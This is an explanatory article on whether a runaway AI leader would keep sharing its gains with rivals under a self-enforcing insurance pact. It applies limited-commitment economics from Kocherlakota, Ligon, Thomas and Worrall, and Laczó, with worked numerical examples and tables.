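# How much of its gains a runaway AI leader would keep sharing without outside enforcement

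## What would it mean for AI rivals to insure each other?

In a sharing pact, rivals in artificial intelligence promise, before any of them knows who will come out ahead, that the one who does (the leader) will share some of its gains with the others (the followers). The rivals may be states, blocs of states or firms. The pact is a form of insurance because each party agrees to give up part of its gains if it wins in return for a share of the leader's gains if it loses.

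Insurance between AI rivals is hard to enforce because the winner has to pay after it has won, and no court can make one state pay another. Since the 1980s, economists have studied insurance without courts using models of limited commitment, in which any party can leave whenever that suits it better. In these models, a lucky party sometimes keeps paying, and economists can calculate how much. AI is a hard case for these models because the lead could be very large and might last.

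### What the promise is worth to each side

Suppose two rivals are equally likely to lead, and the leader gets all the gains while the follower gets nothing. If they agree beforehand to split the gains equally, each gets half for certain. Each would also get half on average without the agreement, so the agreement only removes the difference between winning and losing.

Whether that is worth anything depends on how much a party values extra income when it already has plenty. Economists describe this with a utility function, a formula that turns an amount of income into a score for how much the party values it. A simple choice is the square root, $u(c)=\sqrt{c}$. Under this formula the first quarter of the gains adds 0.5 to the score, and the remaining three quarters together add only another 0.5. A party with such preferences is risk-averse: it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same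 average. For the two rivals the comparison is

- no pact: $\tfrac12\sqrt{1}+\tfrac12\sqrt{0}=0.5$
- equal split: $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$

A guaranteed quarter of the gains would also score 0.5, so each rival should be willing to accept as little as that in place of its even chance of everything.

The pact need not split the gains equally. The guaranteed share, *s*, is the fraction of its income that the leader pays to the follower, which leaves the leader with 1 − *s*. The score beforehand is the average of the square roots of *s* and 1 − *s*.

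| Guaranteed share *s* | Score before the outcome is known | Gap in score between winning and losing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |

With a share of one half, the parties are fully insured, so luck has no effect on how they divide the total. With any smaller share above zero, they are partially insured, and luck matters less than it would without a pact. A share of one tenth provides nearly two thirds of the benefit of an equal split, and a share of one fifth provides more than four fifths. A pact that shares far less than half could therefore still be well worth having.

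*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a case with larger stakes. The United States and China start with 10 units of resources each, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead great enough to take nearly everything. The winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both sides have logarithmic utility, meaning they value every tenfold increase in resources equally, which makes them more averse to risk than the square root formula would. To each of them, the gamble is worth only as much as 100 units for certain, while an even split would give each 5,000.

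In the same example, both sides prefer an equal split to the gamble even at uneven odds, as long as the American chance of winning is between roughly 8 and 92 per cent. With square-root utility and a loser who gets nothing, that range narrows to between about 29 and 71 per cent. A party that valued every unit equally would gain nothing from the pact at even odds, because half for certain and an even chance of everything would both be worth 0.5.

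The case for a pact rests on risk aversion, which is easier to defend for people than for governments. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that most actors gain less from each further unit of wealth, and probably of power too. Most people, they suggest, would much rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of none. Since nobody yet knows who will build the most advanced AI, they conclude that an "insurance-like scheme" to redistribute some of the gains would benefit most actors. They add that a state could become so rich that giving away 0.1 per cent of its income would transform life elsewhere, so the difference between nothing and a little would matter far more than the difference between a little and a lot. But a government that wants supremacy for its own sake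 might well prefer the gamble.

Rivals would also have to make the deal while it is still uncertain who will lead. Forethought compares this to a householder and an insurer, who can strike a deal only before lightning hits the house. Once one rival is nearly sure to lead, it has almost nothing left to insure against, and the joint benefit of a deal shrinks towards zero.

The gains would also arrive over time. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, β, between 0 and 1, which is the weight a party puts on next year relative to this year. With β at 0.95, income ten years away counts for about 60 per cent of the same income today, and with β at 0.8 it counts for about 11 per cent. A less patient leader would be less willing to pay, because its payments fall due now while the protection comes later. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might make people more patient, if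 they expect it to lengthen their lives enough to enjoy distant rewards.

In a sharing pact, AI rivals insure each other against falling behind. Only the leader can pay, and by then it needs the others least. This differs from the liability insurance an AI company might buy to cover accidental harm from its products, where the insurer is outside the race and a court can enforce the policy.

### Who has proposed sharing, and why

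Most proposals to share the gains from AI have aims other than insurance. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sort the motives into three groups. Sharing could speed up growth in poorer countries, and help displaced workers there. It could also make those countries less dependent on foreign technology. The remaining motive is geopolitical, and here the leading states act for their own benefit: they might share in order to

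- persuade other countries to adopt safety standards
- make a race less dangerous by lowering the perceived cost of losing it
- strengthen collective security, for instance by passing on AI that defends computer networks
- win partners against a competitor

Insurance requires that every party have some chance of being the one that pays. A country with no prospect of leading in AI has no gains to pledge, so whatever it receives is aid, or payment for something else. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) fear that sharing schemes will mostly reinforce the dominance of the United States and China. They point to earlier international schemes for genetic resources and outer space that did little for poorer countries. A pact between the United States and China would not by itself address that concern.

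Insurance appeals to the front-runners because it makes losing less harmful, which could slow them down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that is better than human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when racing, but would take 69 under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. They rush because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates and each wants the commercial prize for arriving first. In the model, the contest for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the extra risk of catastrophe if full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and 44 per cent if it carries a 25 per cent chance. The inputs are assumptions for a scenario, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*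 (2026) finds, in a related result, that as the winner's advantage shrinks, a mutual pause becomes stable even among states that fear losing control of AI somewhat less.

A sharing pact is designed to shrink the winner's advantage. In the square-root example, a guaranteed share of a fifth cuts the gap between winning and losing by more than half. But Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI technology could bring a trailing state closer to the front and tempt it into a race it would otherwise have skipped. Sharing money carries less of that risk, though a large enough sum can buy chips and engineers.

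A leading state could also share its gains in exchange for other states' cooperation. The United States might offer money, military protection or supervised access to its best models, and ask other states to follow safety rules or help it keep its lead, which would give its developers more time for safety work. How much it must offer depends on what it asks for. A state that gives up its own frontier programme loses most of its bargaining power, so it may refuse promised payments that could stop at any time. It may want power instead, in the form of the leading models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), offensive military technology, or a veto over what the leader deploys.

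### Why nobody can make the winner pay

Governments that distrust each other can make a promise believable by keeping smaller promises first, admitting inspectors as they do for nuclear sites, ratifying a treaty, proceeding in small steps that either side can reverse, or agreeing in advance on penalties for a breach. All of these methods rely on later consequences, such as sanctions or the loss of future deals, which a leader with a decisive strategic advantage might ignore. Followers can foresee this, so they may refuse to sign a pact that every party, including the eventual leader, would have wanted.

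Forethought accepts that a great power confident it could take most resources for itself would have a strong reason to break the deal, and that threats to its reputation would matter little. Followers can also end up worse off than if nobody had promised anything because, as Dennis and colleagues note, a country that plans around shared benefits becomes more vulnerable when the leading state withdraws them.

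Firms are in a better position at first, because two companies can sign a contract and a court can order the winner to pay. But the order may be weak. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis, examines how English courts would treat the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI firms promise away part of any extremely large profits. Judges might dismiss the lost windfall as "remote speculation" and award little. They also would not order a developer to break a sale of its technology already made to a buyer acting in good faith. A firm on the verge of success could keep its promise and certainly pay, say, 10 per cent of its profits above some level, or break it and face only a chance of paying that much plus legal fees. The analysis concludes that a rational firm would usually break it. It covers one legal system, and its author asks for an experienced barrister to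 check it. But the incentive does not depend on the details of English law, since a firm that owed a trillion dollars a year would gain from spending hundreds of billions on lawyers to escape.

In the extreme case, the firm might be able to defy the courts by force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that a company at the technological frontier could very quickly build an automated military force from scratch. Courts can enforce judgments against a firm only while the state is stronger than the firm.

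Forethought discusses three ways around the problem: keeping the two powers in balance as they grow, so that neither can ever break away; building AI systems that hold their own builders to the terms; and jointly building an enforcer strong enough to deter cheating. It is somewhat hopeful that a mixture of these could work. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would have the two countries develop the leading AI together, and the version of the plan published by LawAI would also split the computing power for running it roughly equally. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports a similar view among players of AI-race simulations, that a good outcome often required agreements protecting the autonomy of rival states, along with technical measures to make those agreements binding.

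Each of these schemes either creates the missing enforcer or stops anyone from getting far ahead, but none exists yet. The latest official step, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that six American companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits, and Gan observes that it sets no penalties. Without an enforcer, a sharing pact has to be self-enforcing, meaning that every party keeps it out of its own interest. At every moment, staying in the pact must be worth at least as much to each party as leaving and living on its own resources, which economists call autarky. This requirement is known as the participation constraint.

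For an AI leader the comparison turns on a handful of quantities besides the discount factor β and the guaranteed share *s*.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | *p* | The chance that this year's leader is still the leader next year |
| Go-alone fraction | φ | The fraction of its income under cooperation that the leader would still have after leaving the pact |
| Penalty | *P* | A one-off loss that the leader suffers for leaving, in years of its income |

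A go-alone fraction of 0.9, for example, means that leaving would reduce the leader's cooperative income by a tenth, perhaps because it would lose customers, suppliers or foreign talent. The guaranteed share is a fraction of the same income, so the two numbers can be compared directly.

The parties could also post a bond, an asset that each hands over in advance and loses if it breaks the pact. The form of the asset matters, because a leader can instantly cut off a follower's access to an AI model but would find it much harder to take back money it has already paid.

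## When does a lucky party keep paying?

A lucky party gains nothing today by sharing with the others, so it shares only if it expects to need them later. *A Theory of Primitive Society, with Special Reference to Law* (Posner, 1980) uses this idea to explain how people without a state insured each other against hunger. Food spoils, so a farmer with a surplus gives part of it to a neighbour whose crop has failed, and the neighbour promises to do the same if their luck reverses. No court enforces the promise, but Posner argued that most people keep it because they want others to go on dealing with them. He made an exception for an old man, who might keep his surplus because he may die before anyone can punish him by refusing help. An AI leader that expected never to fall behind would have the same reason to stop sharing.

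Fafchamps (1992), in *Solidarity Networks in Preindustrial Societies*, doubts that the old man would risk it, since he depends more on other people's goodwill every year. He thinks the young are more likely to abandon the old, whose threat to withhold future help carries little weight. A leader could just as easily drop a follower with no prospect of ever leading.

*Farmers' Cooperatives as Behavior Towards Risk* (Kimball, 1988) turned Posner's verbal argument into a formal model. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had argued that medieval English peasants scattered their plots around the village, giving up about a tenth of their grain, because they had no better protection against a bad harvest. As Richardson (2005) recounts in *The Prudent Village*, Kimball asked whether the farmers could have insured each other informally. He modelled this as a repeated game, in which the same people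 face the same choice many times, and used McCloskey's data on crop yields to set the level of risk. He concluded that mutual insurance should have existed in those villages. Richardson then identified two institutions that worked this way, fraternities and customary poor laws, in which farmers with a surplus helped their neighbours because they expected help in return.

Kimball's result concerns whether such insurance could exist. The economist Narayana Kocherlakota worked out a test for a harder question, whether a lucky party would share everything equally.

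### A fixed total, divided by luck

*Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993 draft, published 1996) studies two parties who care only about themselves. Each period has four steps.

1. Luck divides a fixed total, which counts as 1. One party receives an income of *y* and the other receives 1 − *y*.
2. Both parties see the result.
3. Each may hand over any part of its income to the other, or nothing.
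4. Both consume what they then have, because nothing keeps until the next period.

Luck then divides a new total, and this repeats every period without end. The draws are independent, and both parties have the same chance of getting any given income. In a winner-takes-all contest, *y* is either 1 or 0, each with a chance of one half. This makes the leader less secure than an AI leader would probably be, since one period's winner has only an even chance of winning the next.

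Each party has a utility function *u*, such as the square root, and a discount factor β. Consuming a constant amount *c* forever gives a total discounted utility of $u(c)+\beta u(c)+\beta^2u(c)+\dots = u(c)/(1-\beta)$.

The parties agree on a schedule of payments and on what happens if someone fails to pay. In Kocherlakota's version, any breach ends the payments for good, and each party lives on its own income from then on. The value of going it alone, measured before the next draw, is

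$$V_{aut}=\frac{E[u(y)]}{1-\beta}$$

where $E[u(y)]$ is the average score over all possible draws. In the winner-takes-all contest with square-root preferences, that average is 0.5.

### Why no threat is worse than going it alone

A threat deters only if the parties would carry it out. This threat is credible because a party that expects nothing from the other has no reason to pay, so neither side would want to abandon the punishment once it began.

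No harsher punishment would work. If the injured party demanded extra payments as a fine, the offender could refuse, keep its own income this period, and refuse again in the next. Fafchamps describes the same limit in a village, where people accept a punishment only while it leaves them better off than withdrawing from the group.

Kocherlakota's proof takes two lines. Let *M* be the lowest score that any self-enforcing arrangement can give a party. By paying nothing today, the party keeps at least its own income, and from tomorrow it gets at least *M*. Therefore

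$$M\ge E[u(y)]+\beta M \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M\ge\frac{E[u(y)]}{1-\beta}=V_{aut}$$

Since going it alone is itself self-enforcing, the lowest possible score is $V_{aut}$. The proof assumes that the injured party can respond only by withholding its own payments. Followers who could sanction a leader or seize its assets could threaten it with a score below $V_{aut}$.

### The test for equal sharing

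With the worst credible threat in hand, the participation constraint becomes a formula. After every draw, each party must find that

$$u(c_t)+E_t\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\beta^k u(c_{t+k})\;\ge\;u(y_t)+\beta V_{aut}$$

Here $y_t$ is the party's income in period *t*, $c_t$ is what it consumes under the pact, and $E_t$ is the average over future draws as seen from period *t*. The left side is the value of staying, and the right side is the value of leaving, which means keeping all of today's income and going it alone from tomorrow. A pact is self-enforcing if the inequality holds for both parties after every possible draw, since a party does better by leaving whenever the inequality fails.

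Under full insurance each party consumes the same amount whatever its luck, so the left side never changes. The right side is largest when the party draws the highest possible income, $y_{max}$, and a pact that survives that draw survives all the others. For an equal split, the condition is

$$\frac{u(1/2)}{1-\beta}\;\ge\;u(y_{max})+\beta V_{aut}$$

If an equal split fails, every other fixed split fails too, because the party promised less than half would have even more reason to leave the deal if it won.

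Kocherlakota gives an example in which it does fail, with square-root preferences, a discount factor of 0.5 and a winner-take-all contest.

- staying: $\sqrt{0.5}/(1-0.5)\approx 1.41$
- leaving: $\sqrt{1}+0.5\times\frac{0.5}{1-0.5}=1.5$

The winner leaves, even though both parties would have chosen the equal split beforehand. To keep the winner in, the pact would have to give it a constant share *c* with $\sqrt{c}/0.5\ge 1.5$, or at least about 56 per cent of the total. Either party may turn out to be the winner, so both would need 56 per cent, which adds up to more than the total.

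If one state could make promises it was unable to break, full insurance would become possible again, even with a partner that might walk out. The partner would accept 56 per cent for ever, and the bound state would still prefer the remaining 44 per cent to gambling.

### How patient the winner must be

The example turns on the discount factor. Multiplying both sides of the test by 1 − β gives

$$\sqrt{0.5}\;\ge\;(1-\beta)\cdot 1+\beta\cdot 0.5\;=\;1-\frac{\beta}{2}$$

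and therefore $\beta\ge 2-\sqrt2\approx 0.586$. Below that value, the winner walks away from an equal split, and at or above it the winner stays.

Laczó (2008), in *Riskiness, Risk Aversion, and Risk Sharing*, derives the threshold for any utility function. With a fixed total it is

$$\beta^*=\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{cost}+\text{gain}},\qquad \text{cost}=u(y_{max})-u(1/2),\qquad \text{gain}=u(1/2)-E[u(y)]$$

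The cost is what the winner gives up today by sharing, and the gain is the average value of insurance to it in each later period. In the example, the cost is 0.293 and the gain is 0.207, so the cost divided by the sum of the two is again 0.586.

| Discount factor β | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Smallest fixed share a winner would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.21 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 56% |
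| 0.586 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 3.54 | 3.00 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 14.14 | 10.50 | 28% |

As β approaches 1, the smallest share a winner would accept falls towards a quarter but never reaches it. Before the contest, a quarter is the least that either party would accept. So even very patient parties cannot sustain every split that both would have welcomed in advance. For example, a party with a 26 per cent share would welcome the deal before the contest but not after winning it.

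β measures patience from one draw to the next, so how hard the 0.586 threshold is to meet depends on how often luck changes. With yearly draws it looks easy to meet, since few governments would value next year's income at less than 59 per cent of this year's. If luck changed only once a decade, the parties would need a yearly discount factor of about 0.95.

Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002) point out in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* that the discount factor also includes how likely the parties think the arrangement is to continue. Households need only believe there is some chance of this, not that they are immortal. If a party gives next year a weight of 0.95 but thinks the chance of another round is less than about 62 per cent, its effective discount factor drops below 0.586 and it stops sharing equally.

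Passing the test means that equal sharing can last, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If neither party expects the other to pay, neither pays, and that outcome is also self-enforcing. Kocherlakota does not try to explain how parties arrive at the better outcome. Fafchamps thinks that in villages it depends on negotiation, politics and shared ideas of what is fair.

### If the others forgive, or the winner can save

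The punishment for a breach, ending the pact for ever, hurts the injured party too. Both sides would do better to restart the pact, so a leader might expect the followers to renegotiate. Kocherlakota accepts that allowing for renegotiation would weaken the threat, and that fewer pacts would then survive.

Ligon and colleagues consider a milder rule that shuts out the offender for a fixed number of periods before sharing resumes. They find this makes leaving more attractive but barely changes the form of the best pact. In the square-root example, lengthening a short exclusion matters a lot, but further increases hardly matter.

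| Periods of exclusion | Patience needed for an equal split |
|---|---|
| 1 | impossible |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| For ever | 0.586 |

One period of exclusion never works, because the winner gains 0.293 today and loses only 0.207 tomorrow. Five periods work nearly as well as permanent exclusion. The followers could therefore forgive the leader after several rounds, if they were willing to go without its payments until then.

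Saving is a more serious problem. In Kocherlakota's model, the parties must consume their income at once, and he is unsure whether his results hold if they can store it. Ligon and colleagues cite a result by economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff: if a party can put its winnings into an account that earns a fair return and pays out more when its luck is bad, it can insure itself, and no pact survives unless breaking it carries some extra penalty. Ligon and colleagues set this case aside as unrealistic for poor villages, but it is much more realistic for a rich state or firm, which could spread its AI gains over investments around the world.

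### How the size of the risk matters

A bigger gamble makes going it alone less appealing, but it also means the winner gives up more by sharing. Laczó's formula shows which effect is stronger in each case. In every contest in this table, the parties have square-root preferences and the total is 1.

| Possible incomes | Patience needed for an equal split |
|---|---|
| 0.6 or 0.4, even chances | 0.950 |
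| 0.8 or 0.2, even chances | 0.838 |
| 1 or 0, even chances | 0.586 |
| 1 or 0, a 25% chance of each; otherwise 0.5 | 0.739 |
| 0.8 or 0.2, a 49% chance of each; 1 or 0, a 1% chance of each | 0.881 |

In the first three rows, the patience a winner needs to keep paying falls as the stakes rise. Rivals who split the gains 60 to 40 have little reason to insure each other, so even a fairly patient winner would refuse to hand over a tenth of the total. When the loser would get nothing without a transfer, a much less patient winner will hand over half.

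The third and fourth rows have the same best and worst outcomes, but in the fourth the contest ends in a tie half the time. This lowers the value of insurance without lowering the winner's temptation to stop paying, so the threshold rises. Kocherlakota makes the more general point that full insurance becomes easier to sustain when the possible incomes stay the same but the extreme ones become more likely.

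More risk does not always help. Laczó (2014), in *Does risk sharing increase with risk aversion and risk*, shows that more risk can make full insurance unsustainable when a party's income can take more than three values. For example, the last row adds to the second row a small chance that one side takes everything, which raises the threshold from 0.838 to 0.881. At a discount factor of 0.85, the rivals could share equally before the change but not after it. The rare outcome does little to the average value of insurance, but the pact has to hold even when it occurs, and the winner's temptation to keep everything is then very large. A small chance of a runaway lead in AI, added to an otherwise ordinary competition, would be a risk of this kind.

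The contest also matters less to parties with other income. If each had a safe income equal to half the prize, the threshold in the winner-takes-all contest would rise from 0.586 to 0.868. Laczó proves a general version of this for parties that worry less about a given risk as they get richer. Fafchamps likewise expects prosperity to weaken mutual help, because it makes starvation less likely. Countries with large economies outside AI would have less to fear from losing, and so less reason to keep paying when they won.

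Laczó finds, however, that multiplying every income by the same number doesn't change the threshold for a standard family of utility functions that includes the square root and the logarithm. If AI made the winner and the loser both a thousand times richer, an equal split would be as hard to sustain as before.

### How risk aversion matters

More risk-averse parties will share equally at lower levels of patience, and Laczó proves that this always holds when the total is fixed. The square root is the power function $c^a$ with $a = 0.5$, and a lower $a$ means more risk aversion. In the winner-takes-all contest, the threshold is $\beta^*=2(1-2^{-a})$, which is about 0.32 for $a = 0.25$ and 0.81 for $a = 0.75$. At $a = 1$ the party is risk-neutral, the threshold reaches 1, and no winner shares, however patient it is.

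Forethought's example uses logarithmic preferences, which are more risk-averse than any of these. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. If the United States and China repeated that contest every period, a winner with a discount factor as low as 0.15 would keep to an equal split.

That number comes almost entirely from the preferences, and few people would claim to know a government's preferences that precisely. It also depends on the contest starting again from scratch each time, which seems unlikely when the winner has 10,000 times the loser's resources.

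### What happens after many rounds

The terms of a pact can change after the parties agree to them. Suppose both parties have a discount factor of 0.95 and one, bargaining from a weak position, accepts terms worth 26 per cent of the total. The first time it wins the contest, it can credibly threaten to leave, so its share rises to 28 per cent, the smallest share that keeps a winner in the pact. The share then stays at 28 per cent regardless of who wins later.

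Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, proves that if the parties are patient enough, the best self-enforcing pact eventually becomes full insurance, whatever the starting terms. Their inability to bind themselves then stops mattering. If they are too impatient, the best pact always leaves insurance incomplete in the long run.

If the parties are impatient, the terms between them never settle. Each party's position improves whenever it wins and worsens whenever the other does. After enough rounds the starting terms no longer matter, and both parties face the same range of possible outcomes, even if one began with a better deal. These results depend on the lead changing hands many times, which might not happen in an AI race.

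Parties that fail the test can still partly insure each other. If the loser would otherwise have nothing, a small payment helps it so much that the winner would make one in return for a promise of the same help if their positions were reversed. With square-root preferences, this is true at any discount factor above zero, so a winner too impatient to share equally would still pay something.

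## What does the best pact look like when full insurance fails?

A winner with a discount factor of 0.5 will not hand over half of an all-or-nothing prize, but it will hand over 36 per cent. To see where that number comes from, let *c* be the share that the winner of each period keeps. A party scores $\sqrt{c}$ when it wins and $\sqrt{1-c}$ when it loses, and each is equally likely in every later period. With β at 0.5, the weights on all the later periods (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on) add up to 1, so the whole future counts for as much as today. The winner therefore compares

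- staying: $\sqrt{c}+\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{c}+\tfrac12\sqrt{1-c}\right)=1.5\sqrt{c}+0.5\sqrt{1-c}$
- leaving: $1+0.5=1.5$

At *c* = 0.64, staying is worth 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 to the winner, the same as leaving. The winner would also stay if it kept more than 64 per cent, but the loser would then get less help, and before the contest both parties want the loser to get as much help as possible without making the winner leave.

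This pact gives each party an average score of 0.70 per period. An equal split would give 0.71 and going it alone gives 0.50, so the pact provides about 97 per cent of the benefit of full insurance. The same calculation works for any discount factor below the 0.586 needed for an equal split. The guaranteed share *s* that the winner pays is given by

$$\sqrt{s}=\frac{1-(1-\beta)^2}{1+(1-\beta)^2}$$

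| Discount factor β | Share the winner pays | Benefit, as a percentage of full insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 68% |
| 0.4 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 97% |
| 0.586 and above | 50% | 100% |

As the winner's patience falls, its payment shrinks much faster than the pact's benefit. A winner with a discount factor of 0.3 pays an eighth of the total, but the pact still provides two thirds of the benefit of an equal split.

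### A range for every outcome

When the contest can end in more than two ways, the parties need a rule for moving from one division to the next. Ethan Ligon, Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall worked out such a rule for two households in a village, in the 2002 paper that also considered temporary exclusion. They let the total vary and let one period's luck affect the next.

For each possible outcome, there is a range of divisions. At one end of the range, one party is just willing to stay, and at the other end, the other party is. In the all-or-nothing contest between parties A and B, the ranges for A's share are

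- 64 to 100 per cent when A wins
- 0 to 36 per cent when B wins

When A wins, its share can reach 100 per cent because B has no income that period and would gain nothing by leaving the pact.

Let $x_{t-1}$ be A's share last period, and let $\underline{x}_r$ and $\overline{x}_r$ be the bottom and top of the range for this period's outcome, *r*. The best pact then sets

$$x_t=\begin{cases}\underline{x}_r & \text{if } x_{t-1}<\underline{x}_r\\ x_{t-1} & \text{if } \underline{x}_r\le x_{t-1}\le\overline{x}_r\\ \overline{x}_r & \text{if } x_{t-1}>\overline{x}_r\end{cases}$$

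The parties keep last period's division if it lies within the new range, and otherwise move to the nearest edge of that range. The ranges never change, so the rule and a starting division determine every later payment. If the total varies, Ligon and colleagues apply the rule to the ratio of the parties' marginal utilities, meaning how much each would value a little more income. With a fixed total, that ratio depends only on the division.

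Suppose A and B start from an equal split and the wins go A, A, B, B, A, B. A's share is then 64, 64, 36, 36, 64 and 36 per cent. In this contest, the latest winner always gets 64 per cent, regardless of earlier wins.

When ties are possible, the split also depends on past outcomes. Suppose each party wins everything a quarter of the time, and half the time they tie with equal incomes. With square-root preferences and a discount factor of 0.5, the participation constraints for all three outcomes limit A's share to 80 to 100 per cent when A wins, 41 to 59 per cent in a tie, and 0 to 20 per cent when B wins. Starting again from an equal split, six periods might go as follows.

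| Period | Outcome | A's income | A's share under the pact | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wins | 100 | 80 | A pays 20 |
| 2 | Tie | 50 | 59 | B pays 9 |
| 3 | Tie | 50 | 59 | B pays 9 |
| 4 | B wins | 0 | 20 | B pays 20 |
| 5 | Tie | 50 | 41 | A pays 9 |
| 6 | A wins | 100 | 80 | A pays 20 |

The two parties have equal incomes in periods 2, 3 and 5, but A gets 59 per cent in periods 2 and 3 and 41 per cent in period 5. The party that won most recently does better in a tie. A's share stays the same in period 3 because 59 per cent is already inside the range. In period 4, B's win reduces A's share to 20 per cent, regardless of what happened before.

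Ligon and colleagues show that the same rule applies to a political model by Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul, in which two parties take turns in power and whichever governs may divide a fixed pie. Each party's share depends on its past support as well as on whether it holds power now. The governing party's position is close to that of an AI leader, which would also control everything it had promised to share.

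### Why the smallest change is best

The rule first appeared in a model of wages in Thomas and Worrall's *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (1988). In the model, a risk-averse worker and a firm that doesn't mind risk can each leave at any time and trade at the current market wage, which varies unpredictably. They found that each market wage has a fixed range of contract wages around it, and that the contract wage changes only as much as needed to stay within the current range. As a result, contract wages vary less than market wages.

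In the best contract, wages fall only when the firm would otherwise walk out, and rise only when the worker would. *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (Thomas and Worrall, 2007) explains why with a swap between two dates. Suppose a worker whose utility is the square root of the wage is due to earn 64 this year and 36 next year. Ignoring discounting, the worker's total utility is 8 + 6 = 14. A steady wage of 49 gives the same total, 7 + 7 = 14, but costs the firm 98 instead of 100. The firm can save money this way whenever a wage is due to fall, unless the higher wage next year would make it want to leave. The same argument applies when a wage is due to rise, except that the worker is then the one who might leave.

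Two risk-averse parties sharing a total can both gain by trading away the risk of any change in the division that neither party's participation constraint requires. When one threatens to leave, the other should offer just enough to keep it, because offering more would change the division more than necessary.

They could also try to change the division by even less, giving the new winner less today and promising it more later. This is possible, but Ligon and colleagues show that it makes the overall pattern worse. In the all-or-nothing contest with β at 0.5, suppose A has just won and accepts 60 per cent instead of 64. To keep A's score at 1.5, B would have to promise it about 77 per cent on each further win until B next won. B's score would then be 1.293, compared with 1.300 under the rule. B's gain from keeping four more points today is smaller than its expected loss later, because the extra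 payments fall in periods when B has no income.

### If the others would rather forgive

The ranges also help with Kocherlakota's concern that the parties might renegotiate after a breach instead of ending the pact forever. Ligon and colleagues replace the threat of ending the pact with one that the injured party would want to carry out. The pact restarts on the terms worst for the offender and best for the injured party.

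In the all-or-nothing contest, suppose that A wins and refuses to pay. From the next period, A gets nothing until it wins again, when it gets 64 per cent and the usual pattern resumes. Before the next draw, A's expected score is 1.0, the same as if it went it alone for ever. B's is about 1.53, compared with 1.40 if it forgave A and returned to the old terms, so B would refuse to renegotiate. This greatly weakens the concern about renegotiation, at least in a contest where luck keeps changing. The punishment hurts A only in periods when it loses, so a leader that never lost would never suffer for its breach.

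### When gifts start to look like loans

In the six-period example, A paid 20 in the first period and received 9 in each of the next two. Both parties had equal incomes in those two periods, but A's first payment had given it a claim to later payments.

The economists Stephen Coate and Martin Ravallion (1993) had earlier looked for the best pact without such claims. *Reciprocity Without Commitment* models two self-interested households with independent incomes and no way to enforce a contract. It considers only arrangements in which the same incomes always lead to the same payment, whatever has happened before. In terms of the updating rule, the parties start each period from their original division instead of last period's.

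Under this restriction, the parties in the contest with ties split every tie equally. A winner then expects less from the future, so the most it will give up is 15 per cent instead of 20, and the pact provides 74 per cent of the benefit of full insurance. If the latest winner also gets more than half in ties, the figure rises to 81 per cent in the long run, even though unequal splits by themselves reduce the benefit.

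The difference can be much larger. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (1997), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies*, compared three types of pact between households with logarithmic preferences. Each household has a 10 per cent chance of losing half its income in any period. The households can make

- a fixed payment whenever only one of them has a loss
- a loan, which the borrower partly repays next period unless it then has to help the lender
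- the payments that follow from the updating rule

This table gives the benefit of each pact as a percentage of the benefit of full insurance.

| Discount factor β | Fixed payment | Loan with forgiveness | Best pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.93 | 43% | 80% | 95% |
| 0.92 | 9% | 65% | 89% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 25% | 66% |
| 0.89 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

At a discount factor of 0.92, a household with a fixed-payment pact will hand over only 4 per cent of what full insurance would require. If it can expect some repayment, it will hand over 42 per cent. The repayment is about 36 per cent of the loan, or an interest rate of minus 64 per cent.

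The loan has to include forgiveness of old debt. Under an ordinary debt contract, a household that still owed money could have to help its lender. Its new loan would only cancel its old debt, so it could expect little repayment and might prefer to leave. In this example, Ligon and colleagues find that ordinary debt does no better than fixed payments. Cancelling the old debt makes the household willing to help. The best pact also cancels old debts, so whoever needed help last makes the repayments.

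Households in poor villages often lend to each other without written records or collateral, and both sides understand that a borrower in trouble may pay late or not at all. Economists call this quasi-credit.

A poor party may even have to repay a richer one. Ligon and colleagues describe two households whose incomes can be high, middling or low. One starts with a high income and helps the other, whose income is low. If the helper's income then falls to the middle level while the other's stays low, the poorer household may have to pay the helper, although under full insurance the money would go the other way. This happens when the parties are only just patient enough to share at all.

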